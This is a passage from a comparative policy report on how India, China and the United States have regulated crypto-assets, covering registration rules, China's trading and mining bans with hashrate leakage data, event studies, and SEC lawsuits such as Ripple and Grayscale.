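In March 2023 the government extended its 2002 anti-money-laundering law to crypto businesses. Exchanges had to verify their customers, register with the finance ministry's Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU) and report suspicious transactions to it. These duties applied to any exchange serving Indians, wherever its offices were.

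That gave the government a way to act against foreign exchanges, which the tax had not. In December 2023 the FIU sent notices to nine of them, including Binance, the world's largest, and asked the information technology ministry to block their websites. Binance registered the following year and paid a fine. By May 2026 its standing had improved enough for Parliament's Standing Committee on Finance (2026) to invite its representatives to a hearing alongside ZebPay and WazirX. But the problem persists. EconoTimes' *India's Crypto Industry Creates Self-Regulatory Body After July Panel Report* (2026) notes that the FIU issued notices to 15 more providers on 9 September 2026.

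Registration, unlike a licence, does not require an exchange to hold enough capital or keep customers' coins separate from its own, and no authority is responsible for compensating customers after a loss. In July 2024 hackers stole about $230 million in tokens from WazirX. Customers waited until October 2025 for the exchange to reopen, under a repayment plan that a Singapore court had approved.

### How delay became policy

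The RBI still wants a ban or something close to one. On 2 July 2026 it told the finance committee that crypto-assets threaten an emerging economy like India's and that India should not legalise them at this stage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Warns Parliament Panel on Crypto as Economic Threat* (2026). The income tax department had sided with the RBI by January, according to Sandmark's *Indian Tax Authorities Urging Crypto Clampdown, Aligning with Central Bank* (2026), which cites a Times of India story. But the national institute of chartered accountants told the committee that it supports a comprehensive law.

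In a report on a new securities law, which it presented on 23 July 2026, the committee urged the government to study a law for crypto-assets. It suggested that, until such a law passed, recognised industry bodies could set minimum standards under an official regulator. NDTV's *Weeks After RBI Raised Concerns, Parliament Panel Proposes Crypto Watchdog* named the RBI, the policy's strongest opponent, as one possible supervisor.

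The finance ministry has changed position more than anyone. Its officials worked on a ban in 2019 and talked about regulated trading in 2021. In 2024 Ajay Seth, then its economic affairs secretary, said a discussion paper would appear by September. It did not, and in February 2025 he said the government was reviewing its position because other countries had changed theirs. By September 2026 the ministry was telling the committee that it opposed regulation because of the risks to investors and preferred to promote the RBI's digital currency, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre opposes cryptocurrency regulation over investor risks* (2026).

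The RBI supported a ban, but the government was unwilling to enforce one against millions of holders. The committee and the industry supported a licensing law, but the RBI opposed it and the ministry would not sponsor it. The tax made this stalemate easier for ministers to tolerate, because they could point to a measure already in force. The tax had no expiry date, so it never set them a deadline for a decision.

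### The government's case for waiting

Ministers have argued since at least July 2022 that neither a ban nor regulation can work without international agreement. Crypto-assets cross borders easily, so a strict country loses trade to lenient ones, and the Indian tax is decent evidence for that. But India imposed the tax and the registration duty without waiting for agreement, and the registration duty brought Binance back under Indian law. According to ANI's *Parliament Panel* (2026), the finance committee's survey of other countries found that the United States, Singapore, Britain and the European Union already regulate some crypto-assets under securities law and write separate rules for others.

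The concern about legitimacy is a better argument against regulation. Dawn's *India rejects crypto legislation* (2025) quotes an internal government document of September 2025, which warned that regulation would confer "legitimacy" and "may cause the sector to become systemic". People trust a licensed product more, and banks lend against it more readily, so licensing could create the systemic risk it was meant to control. The document also conceded that a ban would not reach peer-to-peer transfers or decentralised exchanges, which run on software without a company as intermediary.

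The RBI's own findings offer some support for this. *India Says Crypto Poses Limited Risk To Financial Stability In Parliament Statement* (Tsentsura, 2025) reports that in December 2025 a finance minister, citing the RBI's stability report from a year earlier, told Parliament that links between crypto and the regulated financial system remained limited. Keeping crypto away from the banks may have protected them. But the banks may never have been in much danger, which was roughly the Supreme Court's view in 2020, and the limited links are consistent with both explanations.

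The legitimacy argument is also hard to reconcile with a 30% tax. In May 2025 Supreme Court judges hearing a bail application in a bitcoin case asked why the government had no clear policy and said it had already recognised crypto by taxing it. Many buyers probably also see the tax as recognition.

Waiting harmed people who had little say in it. Indian exchanges lost customers to foreign rivals, traders who stayed and complied had their capital tied up, and investors went without protection. In September 2026 the finance ministry reminded the public that crypto products were unregulated and that buyers might have no regulatory recourse for losses, according to Business Standard's *Parliamentary panel may recommend govt for action on monitoring crypto* (2026). Under the definition of paralysis used earlier, India has usable rules against money laundering but none for an exchange that loses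 its customers' coins.

The finance committee had by then held eight meetings on crypto in a year and was drafting a separate report, which was likely to propose closer monitoring and wider consultation. IANS's *Parliamentary panel on Finance selects 46 subjects* (2026) reported that on 24 October the committee again chose crypto-assets as a subject, this time for 2026–27. Four days later the exchanges' trade association set up a standards body chaired by a retired senior civil servant. The body can review its members' practices and recommend corrections, but no law obliges an exchange to follow them.

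## China's ban and what it changed

Chinese regulators began in 2013 with an order to banks, a tool the RBI also used five years later. Exchanges soon found ways around the Chinese order, and the regulators then went further than India ever did. They shut down token sales and exchanges in 2017, banned mining and declared all crypto business illegal in 2021, and rewrote the trading ban in February 2026. Each measure was a notice or announcement that several agencies signed together, not a law passed by the national legislature.

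### The 2013 notice to banks

Bitcoin caught on in China in 2013. State television broadcast a half-hour documentary about it in May, and by October some online merchants accepted it and BTC China had overtaken Japan's Mt. Gox as the busiest exchange, according to *Bitcoin's Uncertain Future in China* (Gloudeman, 2014). In November the price reached nearly $1,200, more than 50 times its level a year earlier.

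On 5 December the central bank, the industry ministry and the banking, securities and insurance regulators barred banks and payment companies from handling bitcoin. According to the Law Library of Congress, the notice classed bitcoin as a virtual commodity that the public could trade freely after a warning about the risks. The ban was indirect, like the RBI's order of 2018.

The central bank enforced it in stages, often without publishing anything. On 16 December it told the largest payment companies, including Alipay, to stop processing crypto transactions by the end of January. Two days later BTC China stopped accepting deposits in yuan. Exchanges then took customers' money directly into their own corporate bank accounts. In March 2014 the magazine Caixin reported that the central bank had ordered banks to close those accounts by 15 April, but the three largest exchanges said they had received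 no official notice. Some learned of it from their local bank branches. During this period, the central bank's governor, Zhou Xiaochuan, said publicly that banning bitcoin was out of the question and compared bitcoin to stamp collecting.

Gloudeman found that by May the yuan's share of world bitcoin trading had recovered to its level before the March reports. The exchanges stayed open for another three years.

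### The 2017 closure of token sales and exchanges

The next trigger was a boom in initial coin offerings, in which a start-up raises money by selling newly created tokens to the public. *靴子落地* (2017), a commentary by the law firm Han Kun, cites an official expert committee that counted 65 completed offerings in China in the first half of 2017. The offerings raised 2.616 billion yuan, or roughly $390 million, from 105,000 purchases. The average purchase was about 25,000 yuan, a large sum for a household to put into a token with no track record.

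At 3 p.m. on 4 September seven bodies announced that token sales were illegal. The internet regulator and the agency that registers companies had joined the five signatories of 2013. The announcement took effect at once (Norton Rose Fulbright, 2017). Han Kun's lawyers wrote that nobody had expected anything so fast or so severe. The regulators classed token sales as public fundraising without official approval, which was already an offence under Chinese law.

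The same announcement barred trading platforms from exchanging crypto-assets for ordinary money, buying or selling tokens themselves, or setting prices. Officials could block the website of a platform that disobeyed, remove its app from app stores or suspend its business licence, but they mostly got platforms to comply by talking to the owners. On 15 September a Beijing working group called in the heads of the city's exchanges and told them to stop registering customers and to name the day trading would end. The exchanges had closed by the end of the month, according to *Regulation of ICO in China* (Xun, Ke and Wei, 2017), a Tsinghua University report that called the ban necessary because of the danger of fraud and money laundering.

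In July 2018 the central bank said that 88 trading platforms and 85 token-sale platforms had basically all left the market, and that the yuan's share of world bitcoin trading had dropped from over 90% to under 1%. The drop in the yuan's share overstates the ban's effect. Chinese exchanges had charged no trading fees until January 2017, so traders could inflate their volumes for free, and the yuan's share collapsed once fees came in, months before the closures. Still, no large exchange operated openly in mainland China after September 2017, and customers who wanted one had to use a foreign exchange.

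### The 2021 ban on mining and trading

Miners had stayed in China. In January 2018 a government group asked the provinces to end cheap electricity, tax breaks and land deals for them, and some mines closed, but China remained the centre of the industry. The State Council committee's call of 21 May 2021 changed that, and provincial officials began shutting mines within weeks. Two groups of agencies published the detailed rules in two notices on 24 September.

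The mining notice came from the state planning commission, the central bank and nine other authorities, according to China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021). Its stated reasons were energy use, carbon emissions and the industry's small contribution to the economy. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) reported that the planners banned new projects, forbade power companies to supply miners, cut off public funding and made preventing new mines part of how Beijing grades local governments on saving energy. That last step mattered because local officials had profited from miners, who bought surplus electricity.

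Ten bodies, including the country's highest court and its chief prosecutors, signed the People's Bank of China's *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading*. The notice cites nine existing laws, regulations and State Council documents as its authority. It treats every crypto business, from exchanging tokens to publishing prices, as an illegal financial activity. It also extends the ban to foreign exchanges that serve Chinese residents over the internet. Beijing could not easily reach those companies, so the notice makes their staff in China liable, along with anyone in China who knowingly supplies them with advertising, payment or technical services.

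The ten bodies made provincial governments responsible for enforcement. They told banks to monitor payments, internet regulators to close websites and apps, and company registrars to refuse business names containing words such as "cryptocurrency". They did not make it an offence to own bitcoin, but people who bought it had no legal protection. A contract to invest in crypto-assets was void if it offended "public order and good morals", and the buyer had to bear the loss.

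### What a court could review

A Chinese exchange could not have brought the case that the Indian exchanges won in 2020. Article 13 of *The Administrative Litigation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) bars courts from accepting complaints against administrative decisions and orders "with general binding force". A company can sue over a specific act, such as a fine, and in that suit ask the court to examine the document the officials relied on. If the judges find the document unlawful, they can decline to apply it and recommend a correction, but they cannot annul it.

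Even this route was hard to use in crypto cases. The Supreme People's Court had signed the 2021 notice, so a lower court would have had to question a text its own superior had helped issue. When officials closed an exchange by calling in its managers for a talk, they may have left no written decision to challenge. The absence of a successful lawsuit therefore indicates little about whether the ban was proportionate.

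Chinese judges heard private disputes over cryptocurrency, but for years they disagreed about whether the law protected people's holdings. Mik (2026), in *Crypto landscapes in China and Hong Kong*, cites a count of 2,968 crypto cases between 2014 and 2022, 54% of them civil contract cases. Two courts refused to help a customer of the exchange Huobi who had lost about 123,000 Tether tokens, each worth a dollar, because they saw no lawful interest to protect. Other judges treated bitcoin as a commodity that people could buy and hold, and in 2020 one worker won the right to bitcoin owed as pay.

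After September 2021 the courts became stricter, and the Supreme People's Court applied the public-order rule even to a contract for writing mining software. Mik points out that the wording could still be read to leave some crypto contracts valid, since it voids only those that offend public order. People therefore cannot easily tell before signing whether a contract is valid. The ban could thus harm the people it was meant to protect, because a court might not enforce a fraud victim's contract.

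### The 2026 replacement

On 6 February 2026 the central bank and seven other bodies repealed the 2021 trading notice and replaced it with Notice No. 42. According to Conventus Law, they had the State Council's approval and had agreed the text with the highest court and the prosecutors.

A revival of cryptocurrency trading prompted the notice. The People's Bank of China's *A Joint Meeting convened to Curb Speculations in Virtual Currency Trading* (2025) reports that officials who met that November claimed notable results since 2021 but conceded that speculation had resurged. They worried most about stablecoins, tokens that hold a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar, because people can use them to move money across borders without identity checks. Caixin's *China Reinforces Crypto Ban, Maps Rules for Real-World-Asset Tokens* (2026) also linked the notice to a surge of market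 interest in the second half of 2025.

The new notice keeps nearly everything in the old one, including the ban on crypto business, the liability of people who help foreign exchanges and the inspection and closure of mines. Liao, Xia and colleagues (2026), lawyers who compared the two texts, found that the main additions concern activity abroad. Chinese companies now need approval to issue crypto-assets offshore, even through foreign firms they control. The notice does not define "control". It also bans unapproved stablecoins that track the yuan, wherever the issuer is based.

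One part is looser, since companies may now sell tokens abroad that represent Chinese assets, such as a stream of loan repayments, if they first file with the securities regulator. Charltons' *China's Regulatory Position on Virtual Currencies and RWA* (2026) describes this as the first lawful pathway of its kind. Chinese regulators have thus begun to write a licensing rule for one product while keeping the ban on the rest. Neither the 2021 ban nor its successor has a sunset clause.

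Enforcement has continued under the February notice. In the autumn of 2026 Solana, a network with its own widely traded token, advertised on the outside of the Citigroup tower in Shanghai's financial district and planned a series of events in China. The central bank, the police and other authorities stopped one event shortly before it opened and began investigating those involved, according to FintecDaily's *Solana高调“入沪”被紧急叫停！央行有关司局回应* (2026). A central bank official said promoting Solana broke the notice. The newest measure, a State Council regulation, is narrower and requires banks to monitor crypto payments connected with gambling abroad, according to EconoTimes' *China Regulation Covers Virtual-Currency Use in Cross-Border Gambling From Jan. 1, 2027* (2026).

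### How researchers locate bitcoin miners

The mining ban produced the best data on leakage in any of the three countries, but a flaw in the data misled many readers in 2021.

Miners don't have to register their machines, but most join a pool, a service that combines the work of many miners and shares out the rewards. The pool's operator can see the internet address each miner connects from, which usually indicates a country. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, at the University of Cambridge, obtained combined location data from four pools (BTC.com, Poolin, ViaBTC and Foundry) and used it to estimate each country's share of the whole network.

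Researchers infer total hashrate from the public ledger rather than from location data, by comparing how fast new blocks appear with how hard the puzzle is at the time. Miners can disguise their location by using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their traffic appear to come from somewhere else, but this does not hide the network's total computing power.

That total fell by 38% in June 2021, according to the Cambridge centre's *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021). The drop roughly matched China's share before the crackdown, which suggests that Chinese miners switched off at about the same time. Their reported share fell from a high of 75.5% in September 2019 to 34.3% in June 2021, and was zero in July and August.

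Three countries took up most of the slack by August. Their reported shares of world hashrate changed as follows:

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |

Kazakhstan's computing power peaked in October 2021 and then fell, because power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown forced miners to stop temporarily. Its share of the network fell further because computing power elsewhere was still growing. Russia's computing power shrank by about a third. The network's total computing power had almost returned to its old level by December 2021 and set a record in February 2022.

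### Why China's share was never really zero

In September 2021 China's reported share of Bitcoin mining jumped from zero to 22.3%. It was 21.1% in January 2022, second to the United States, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Miners cannot build that much capacity in a month, because they need warehouses, transformers and an electricity supply that inspectors will not notice. The centre concluded that many Chinese miners had probably kept working in secret behind foreign addresses, then become confident enough to use Chinese ones again. CoinDesk's *China Can’t Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022) reached the same conclusion, but added that the larger and more visible operators had moved at least some of their machines abroad.

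The centre's own figures support this. Hashrate is measured in exahashes per second (EH/s), each a billion billion guesses a second. The American figures for August imply a world total of about 121 EH/s, and the Chinese figures for September imply about 137. The total therefore grew by about 16 EH/s while China's reported hashrate rose by 30.5, so reported hashrate outside China must have fallen by about 14 EH/s. Unless foreign miners switched off machines on that scale, nearly half of China's comeback consisted of machines that the August map showed in other countries.

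Some Chinese miners who hid their location probably appeared to be in Germany or Ireland. Together the two countries had 9.2% of world hashrate in August 2021, although the centre knew of no significant mining in either. By January 2022 their combined share had dropped to 5%, as one would expect if Chinese miners were no longer hiding their location. These figures are rough because the pools don't cover the whole network.

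The June shutdown is visible in the ledger. Miners moved some machines abroad and probably restarted others in China within weeks. Those who stayed used scattered small sites and off-grid electricity, and many seem to have decided that the risk was tolerable.

Miners still operate in China. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Hashrate Index, a mining data service, put China's share of Bitcoin mining at about 14%, the third largest in the world. By then the whole network had passed 1,000 EH/s, so China's share was more computing power than all the world's miners had in August 2021, though newer machines use much less electricity for the same work. EconoTimes' *China’s State Council Details Oversight of Tokenization, Virtual Currencies* (2026) noted that a year later the State Council was still reporting to lawmakers on its efforts to curb mining.

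### Leakage depends on the harm

The mining data give a rough estimate of leakage for the overreaction formula given earlier. China had about 38% of world hashrate before the crackdown and 21% in January 2022, when the world total was close to its old level. On that basis, about 55% of Chinese mining survived the ban or came back, and this share is the leakage inside China.

That is the right figure if the harm is pressure on China's own power supply. If the harm is carbon emissions, the right figure is the global one, because a tonne of carbon dioxide from Kazakhstan warms China as much as one from Sichuan. Global hashrate recovered completely within eight months, so leakage was about 100%, even before allowing for the kind of electricity miners used after moving.

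De Vries, Gallersdörfer, Klaassen and Stoll, in *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint* (2022), estimated that the renewable share of bitcoin's electricity fell from about 42% in 2020 to about 25% in August 2021. Miners had lost access to cheap Chinese hydropower and moved partly to coal power in Kazakhstan and gas in the United States. If that is right, the ban raised emissions per unit of mining, the opposite of what the planners intended. But the estimate relies on the Cambridge map for August 2021, when the map wrongly showed no mining in China. Many of the miners hidden there may still have been using hydropower, which is plentiful in summer. Emissions probably rose, but by less than the study implies.

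The ban also harmed people who had no say in it. Kazakhstan suffered repeated power cuts in late 2021 after miners arrived in large numbers, and its government raised taxes on mining and pursued unregistered operators. A government that counts only domestic effects will leave such harm out of *L* and overestimate what its ban achieves. The same problem arises with AI models that users can reach from abroad.

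### Crypto trading after the ban

Trading is harder to measure than mining because nobody has a reliable figure for the period before the ban. The best current numbers come from Chainalysis, which traces payments on public ledgers for banks and governments. International Business Times' *China's Crypto Ban Pushed $104 Billion in Stablecoin Payments Outside Regulated Firms* (2026) reports Chainalysis's estimate that wallets in mainland China moved $104.1 billion in stablecoins in the year to June 2026, in 18.1 million transfers averaging about $5,750. The users held their own tokens, so no bank or exchange checked the payments.

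The same wallets held only about $3.1 billion on average, so each dollar changed hands roughly every eleven days. That pattern fits payments better than saving or speculation, and some of the transfers are presumably foreign customers paying Chinese exporters. The number of wallets sending stablecoins directly to one another grew 43-fold between early 2024 and mid-2026.

These figures are uncertain because Chainalysis has to infer which wallets are Chinese and may count the same money several times as it moves between wallets. The $104 billion total also doesn't measure leakage, because stablecoins were far less common in 2021 and much of this activity is new. The figures do show that a large payment system now operates in China without the identity checks that licensed firms would carry out. Hong Kong has its own legal system and licenses crypto firms, and the money there passed through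 those firms.

Criminals use the unlicensed channel too. Chainalysis also estimated that Chinese-language networks laundered $16.1 billion in crypto-assets through nearly 1,800 wallets in 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2026). This was about a fifth of the $82 billion laundered in crypto worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). "Chinese-language" includes groups based outside China, so not all of this laundering can be attributed to the ban.

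### How markets reacted to crypto rules

Newspapers often judged a Chinese measure by how the bitcoin price moved afterwards. Cheddar reported that it fell more than 9% in the hours after the notices of September 2021. After the 2013 notice and the orders to payment companies, the price in China fell more than 50% from its peak on 1 December. In April 2014 it dropped 10% overnight when banks closed exchanges' accounts, and it rose nearly 20% when governor Zhou said he could not ban bitcoin. These are raw price changes, and some of them would have happened anyway. Measuring from a peak also exaggerates any fall, because the price after a peak is lower by definition.

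Economists use an event study to separate the effect of news from ordinary movement. They first estimate the return that an asset would have earned on the day without the news, *E(R)*, from its behaviour in the preceding weeks or from the movement of the wider market. They subtract this from the actual return *R*. The difference is the abnormal return:

*AR* = *R* − *E(R)*

They then add up the abnormal returns over a short window around each announcement and average the totals across many announcements, so that unrelated news cancels out.

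If bitcoin normally gains 0.2% a day, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, a 9% fall is an abnormal return of −9.2%, which is more than two standard deviations from normal and unlikely to be chance. But most rules have smaller effects. With ten such announcements, chance alone gives the average an error of about 1.3 points (4 divided by the square root of 10), so a researcher could not reliably detect an average effect below about 2.5%. The choice of benchmark also matters. Ether, the second-largest crypto-asset, fell almost 10% on the same day in September 2021. That was a large fall by ether's own past standards, but its abnormal return relative to bitcoin was less than one percentage point because the news had hit the whole market.

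Auer and Claessens, in *Regulating cryptocurrencies* (2018), applied the method to about 150 news events between 2015 and mid-2018 for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. They found that prices reacted strongly, falling most on news of general bans or of regulators treating tokens as securities, and less on news about money-laundering controls and limits on links with banks. Prices rose on news of legal frameworks designed for crypto-assets, and general warnings had no clear effect. They concluded that national rules can affect crypto markets because these markets depend on regulated banks and are partly separate from country to country.

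Feinstein and Werbach came to nearly the opposite view in *The Impact of Cryptocurrency Regulation on Trading Markets* (2021). They compared trading on a range of exchanges before and after regulatory measures from around the world. Almost all their results were null. They saw little sign that regulation drove traders away, and argued that governments should worry less about losing business to lenient countries.

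The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Auer and Claessens looked mainly at prices, which can move within minutes of a news report even if nobody changes exchange. Feinstein and Werbach looked at trading activity, which responds more slowly and varies a lot for other reasons, so a modest effect is easy to miss. The studies also examined different kinds of events. A news story may report a rumour that surprises everyone, while a formal measure often confirms what traders already expect. By September 2021, traders had known for four months that Beijing was cracking down, and the price already reflected much of the damage.

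An average over many countries can also hide an extreme case. China's closure of its exchanges in 2017 ended trading on them, which is clear without an event study. The Indian tax suggests that traders do move when a rule applies to every sale, but most rules in such samples were far milder. Neither study can determine whether a ban was worthwhile, because a falling bitcoin price is a loss to holders everywhere and does not measure how much fraud a rule prevented.

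### The case for the ban

The 2017 closure is the easiest to defend. Token sales were growing fast, many were fraudulent, and some buyers had no experience of investing. Regulators acted within months of the boom, before the price peaked that December, and the exchanges shut in under four weeks without a disorderly collapse. When the price then fell by four-fifths in a year, mainland China had no large exchange that could fail or attract new buyers.

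When TerraUSD and FTX collapsed in 2022, customers outside China ended up in bankruptcy proceedings. Chinese households could still lose money on foreign platforms, but using those platforms took more effort. They could not respond to an advertisement, link a bank card and buy a token in five minutes. This friction probably kept many people out, particularly the cautious and inexperienced ones whom regulators most want to protect. In India, which kept its exchanges open without licensing them, thieves stole customer funds from the exchange WazirX.

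Beijing's main reason for the ban was probably to control capital flight. China limits how much money people may move abroad, and each person may buy only $50,000 of foreign currency a year. An open exchange would let anyone buy bitcoin with yuan, send it overseas and sell it for dollars. In September 2026 the Ministry of State Security was still warning that crypto-assets disrupt the management of foreign exchange, according to Global Times' *Virtual currencies not a legal ‘safe haven’ for criminal activities* (2026). Trading privately with a stranger costs more than using an exchange and carries a risk of fraud or a frozen bank account, so the ban must deter some people. The stablecoin figures show that it does not deter everyone, and officials now know less about the remaining traders than they would if those people used a licensed exchange.

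The mining ban is harder to defend on its stated grounds. It freed some electricity in China, at least for a time, but did little or nothing for the climate. The planners could have charged miners more for electricity or confined them to places with surplus hydropower. Miners would then have had less reason to hide, and their machines would have stayed where officials could count them.

Hong Kong offers a partial test of whether licensing would have done better than the trading ban. Liao and colleagues describe the city as something of a testing ground for Chinese policy, where regulators can try licences for exchanges and stablecoins while the mainland stays closed. But Hong Kong is a rich financial centre whose regulators do not have to enforce capital controls, as the mainland's do, so a licensing system that works there might still fail on the mainland.

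## The United States: crypto policy made through lawsuits

The SEC mostly tried to control crypto through lawsuits, whereas India's central bank and China's ministries gave orders. From 2017 to 2024, the SEC treated many tokens as securities and sued companies that sold or listed them without registering. It wrote no special rules for token sales in those years, although the industry asked for them. The SEC won many of these lawsuits, but the policy depended on who ran the agency.

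### How a 1946 test applies to tokens

Anyone who sells a security to the American public must register the sale with the SEC under the Securities Act of 1933, or qualify for an exemption. To register, the seller must publish audited accounts, the risks of the business and the planned use of the money. A 1934 law also requires companies that run a securities market or broker securities trades to register.

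The 1933 Act lists "investment contracts" as securities, along with shares and bonds, but does not define the term. The Supreme Court defined it in 1946, in *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* Howey sold strips of a Florida orange grove to visitors from other states, many of them guests at a hotel it owned. Most buyers also hired a sister company to tend the trees and sell the fruit. The Court decided that they had in effect bought a stake in a citrus business, regardless of what the paperwork called it.

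*Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), a joint document by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, lists the three parts of the Howey test. A sale is an investment contract only if it involves an investment of money, in a common enterprise, with an expectation of profits derived from the efforts of others.

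In 2017, Kik, a Canadian messaging company, sold a token called Kin for nearly $100 million.

1. Buyers paid in dollars or in ether, so they had invested money.
2. Kik put the proceeds in one bank account and spent them on its own operations and on the apps where people would one day use Kin. The buyers' fortunes therefore rose and fell together, which made it a common enterprise.
3. Kik's chief executive told audiences that the supply of Kin was fixed, so its value would go up if demand grew. Demand depended on Kik, because at launch there was little to spend Kin on except digital stickers. Buyers were therefore expecting profits from Kik's efforts.

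Kik argued that people would buy Kin to use as a currency. In September 2020 a federal judge in New York ruled for the SEC, and Kik agreed to pay $5 million.

The Howey test is harder to apply after the first sale. An orange is not a security, even if the Howey company sold the grove it grew in as part of an investment contract. By the same logic, a token might be an ordinary object that a company once sold with promises attached, and someone who later buys it from a stranger on an exchange may have no contract with the company. Exchanges make money from such resales, so the legality of their business in the United States depended on a question that the Howey decision had not settled.

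### From a warning to 46 cases a year

The SEC first took a public position on tokens after a theft. In 2016 The DAO, an investment fund that ran on software and had no managers in the usual sense, sold tokens for ether worth about $150 million. A hacker then drained about a third of it. In a July 2017 report, the SEC concluded that the tokens were securities. It punished nobody but used the report to warn everyone else.

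Most of the early cases concerned companies that had sold their own tokens. The most successful was against the messaging service Telegram, which had raised $1.7 billion from about 170 investors in 2018 for a token called the Gram. In October 2019, the SEC obtained an emergency order to stop Telegram from delivering the Grams, which were due within weeks. Telegram argued that it had lawfully sold contracts to wealthy investors, and that the Grams themselves would be a currency. A judge found in March 2020 that the investors were likely to resell the Grams to the public at once, so the sale to investors and the resale to the public formed a single unregistered sale. Telegram returned more than $1.2 billion, roughly 70% of the money, and paid an $18.5 million penalty. This was a rare case in which the SEC acted before any member of the public had bought tokens from the original investors.

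The SEC sued Ripple on 22 December 2020, the day before SEC chairman Jay Clayton left office. Ripple had been selling the cryptocurrency XRP since 2013. The SEC also sued two of its executives, Christian Larsen and Brad Garlinghouse (Barber, Cieplak and colleagues, *SEC v. Ripple*, 2023). XRP's price fell by more than half in about a week, and several US exchanges stopped trading it. A judge did not rule on whether XRP was a security until two and a half years later.

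Under the next chairman, Gary Gensler, the SEC turned to crypto trading platforms. Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that tracks the agency's cases, counted 20 crypto actions in 2021, 30 in 2022 and 46 in 2023. It counted 125 in Gensler's whole term, compared with 70 under Clayton. The SEC had brought 24 in 2023 by mid-July, according to Patterson Belknap's *SEC v. Ripple Labs*.

The two largest lawsuits came a day apart in June 2023. The SEC accused Binance of running unregistered businesses, mishandling customers' money and lying about its controls. It accused Coinbase of acting as an exchange, a broker and a clearing agency for securities without registering as any of them, but did not allege fraud. Judges let most of both cases go ahead in 2024, though the Binance judge dismissed the claim about others reselling Binance's own token.

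The SEC's biggest win in court was against Terraform, the company behind TerraUSD. In December 2023 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that Terraform had sold unregistered securities, and in April 2024 a jury found the company and its founder, Do Kwon, liable for fraud. They had falsely told investors that a Korean payment app used Terraform's ledger and that their software had rescued TerraUSD's price in May 2021. In fact, a trading firm had secretly bought tokens to prop it up. Terraform and Kwon agreed to pay about $4.5 billion, but the company was bankrupt, so the SEC could expect to collect little of it.

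The SEC already knew about Terraform when TerraUSD collapsed. It had subpoenaed Kwon over a different product eight months earlier, in September 2021, and it sued nine months after the collapse.

### Why Ripple won half its case

On 13 July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres gave a ruling on XRP that pleased neither side entirely. She applied the Howey test separately to each way in which Ripple had parted with its tokens:

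| Transaction | Value | Investment contract? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sales to institutions under written contracts | $728 million | Yes | Buyers knew they were funding Ripple and expected its work to raise the price |
| Ripple's sales on exchanges | $757 million | No | Buyers could not tell whether the seller was Ripple or a stranger |
| Payments in XRP to employees and developers | $609 million | No | The recipients had not invested money |

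Based on how exchange sales worked, Judge Torres concluded that the evidence did not show exchange buyers relying on Ripple's efforts in the way institutional buyers did. An exchange matches bids and offers without telling either side who the other is. From 2017 onwards, Ripple accounted for less than 1% of XRP trading, according to Blockworks' *Judge rules in SEC case vs Ripple*, so very little of the buyers' money went to the company.

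As a result, hedge funds got the protection of securities law, while amateurs buying on their phones, for whom the disclosure rules mainly exist, did not. A buyer who has read Ripple's advertising may also expect Ripple to push up the price no matter who sold the token. Rakoff, who sat in the same New York courthouse as the Ripple judge, took roughly that view 18 days later in the Terraform case, writing that Howey drew no distinction between people who bought from the company and people who bought from somebody else.

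Ripple had also argued that it could not have known the law applied to it. Torres rejected this argument for the institutional sales, partly because a law firm had warned the company years earlier (Donohue, 2023, *Court's Ruling Splits Partly in Favor of SEC and Partly for Ripple*). In 2024 the court ordered Ripple to pay $125 million, though the SEC had asked for nearly $2 billion. Both sides dropped their appeals in August 2025, so no appeals court resolved the disagreement between Torres and Rakoff.

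### The arbitrary-and-capricious standard in use

A company that the SEC sues can defend itself, but it usually cannot ask a court to strike down the policy behind the lawsuit, because the agency has broad discretion over whom to sue. Under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, courts can strike down an agency's formal decisions, such as a rule or the refusal of an application. Crypto companies therefore needed a written refusal from the SEC to challenge its policy in court.

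Grayscale, an investment company, applied to turn its bitcoin fund into one whose shares would trade on a stock exchange. The SEC refused in June 2022, citing the risk of fraud and manipulation in the market for bitcoin itself. But it had already approved two similar funds that held bitcoin futures, which are contracts to buy or sell bitcoin at a set price on a later date. Grayscale pointed out that bitcoin and futures prices had a correlation of 99.9%, so manipulating either market would affect both kinds of fund. The same futures exchange also watched for manipulation in each case.

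In August 2023 the appeals court in Washington set aside the SEC's refusal because the agency had not explained why it treated similar products differently, according to Justia's *Grayscale Investments, LLC v. SEC* (2023). The judges did not find that bitcoin funds were safe, and they left the SEC's approval test unchanged, as Jones Day's *Grayscale Scores Win Against the SEC* (2023) emphasises. The agency could in principle have refused again with better reasons, but in January 2024 it approved 11 bitcoin funds, which Gensler called the most sustainable path after the ruling.

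Coinbase used the same standard to challenge the SEC's silence. In July 2022 it petitioned the agency to write rules on when securities law covers tokens. The SEC refused in December 2023, in a letter that gave its reasons in one paragraph. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Third Circuit Demands Greater Clarity From SEC Regarding Digital Asset Regulation* (2025) lists three reasons: the SEC disagreed that existing law was unworkable for tokens, had other priorities, and preferred to move in small steps.

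On 13 January 2025 three judges of the Third Circuit appeals court unanimously found these reasons inadequate. They said the agency could not simply assert that existing law works when the petition had explained in detail why it doesn't. The agency could put other work first, but it had to say something about what that work was and why it mattered more. The judges sent the petition back for a proper answer.

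The SEC won the larger argument, though, because the judges held that it had no duty to write rules and did not have to prefer rules to lawsuits, as Jones Day's *Unanimous Third Circuit SEC Must Justify Crypto Rulemaking Refusal* (2025) explains. Courts force an agency to start writing rules only in "the rarest and most compelling of circumstances", as quoted in Mondaq's *US Appeals Court Orders the SEC to Revisit Digital Asset Rulemaking*. Judge Stephanos Bibas agreed with the result but criticised the SEC more sharply in a separate opinion, arguing that its old regulations fitted the new technology badly.

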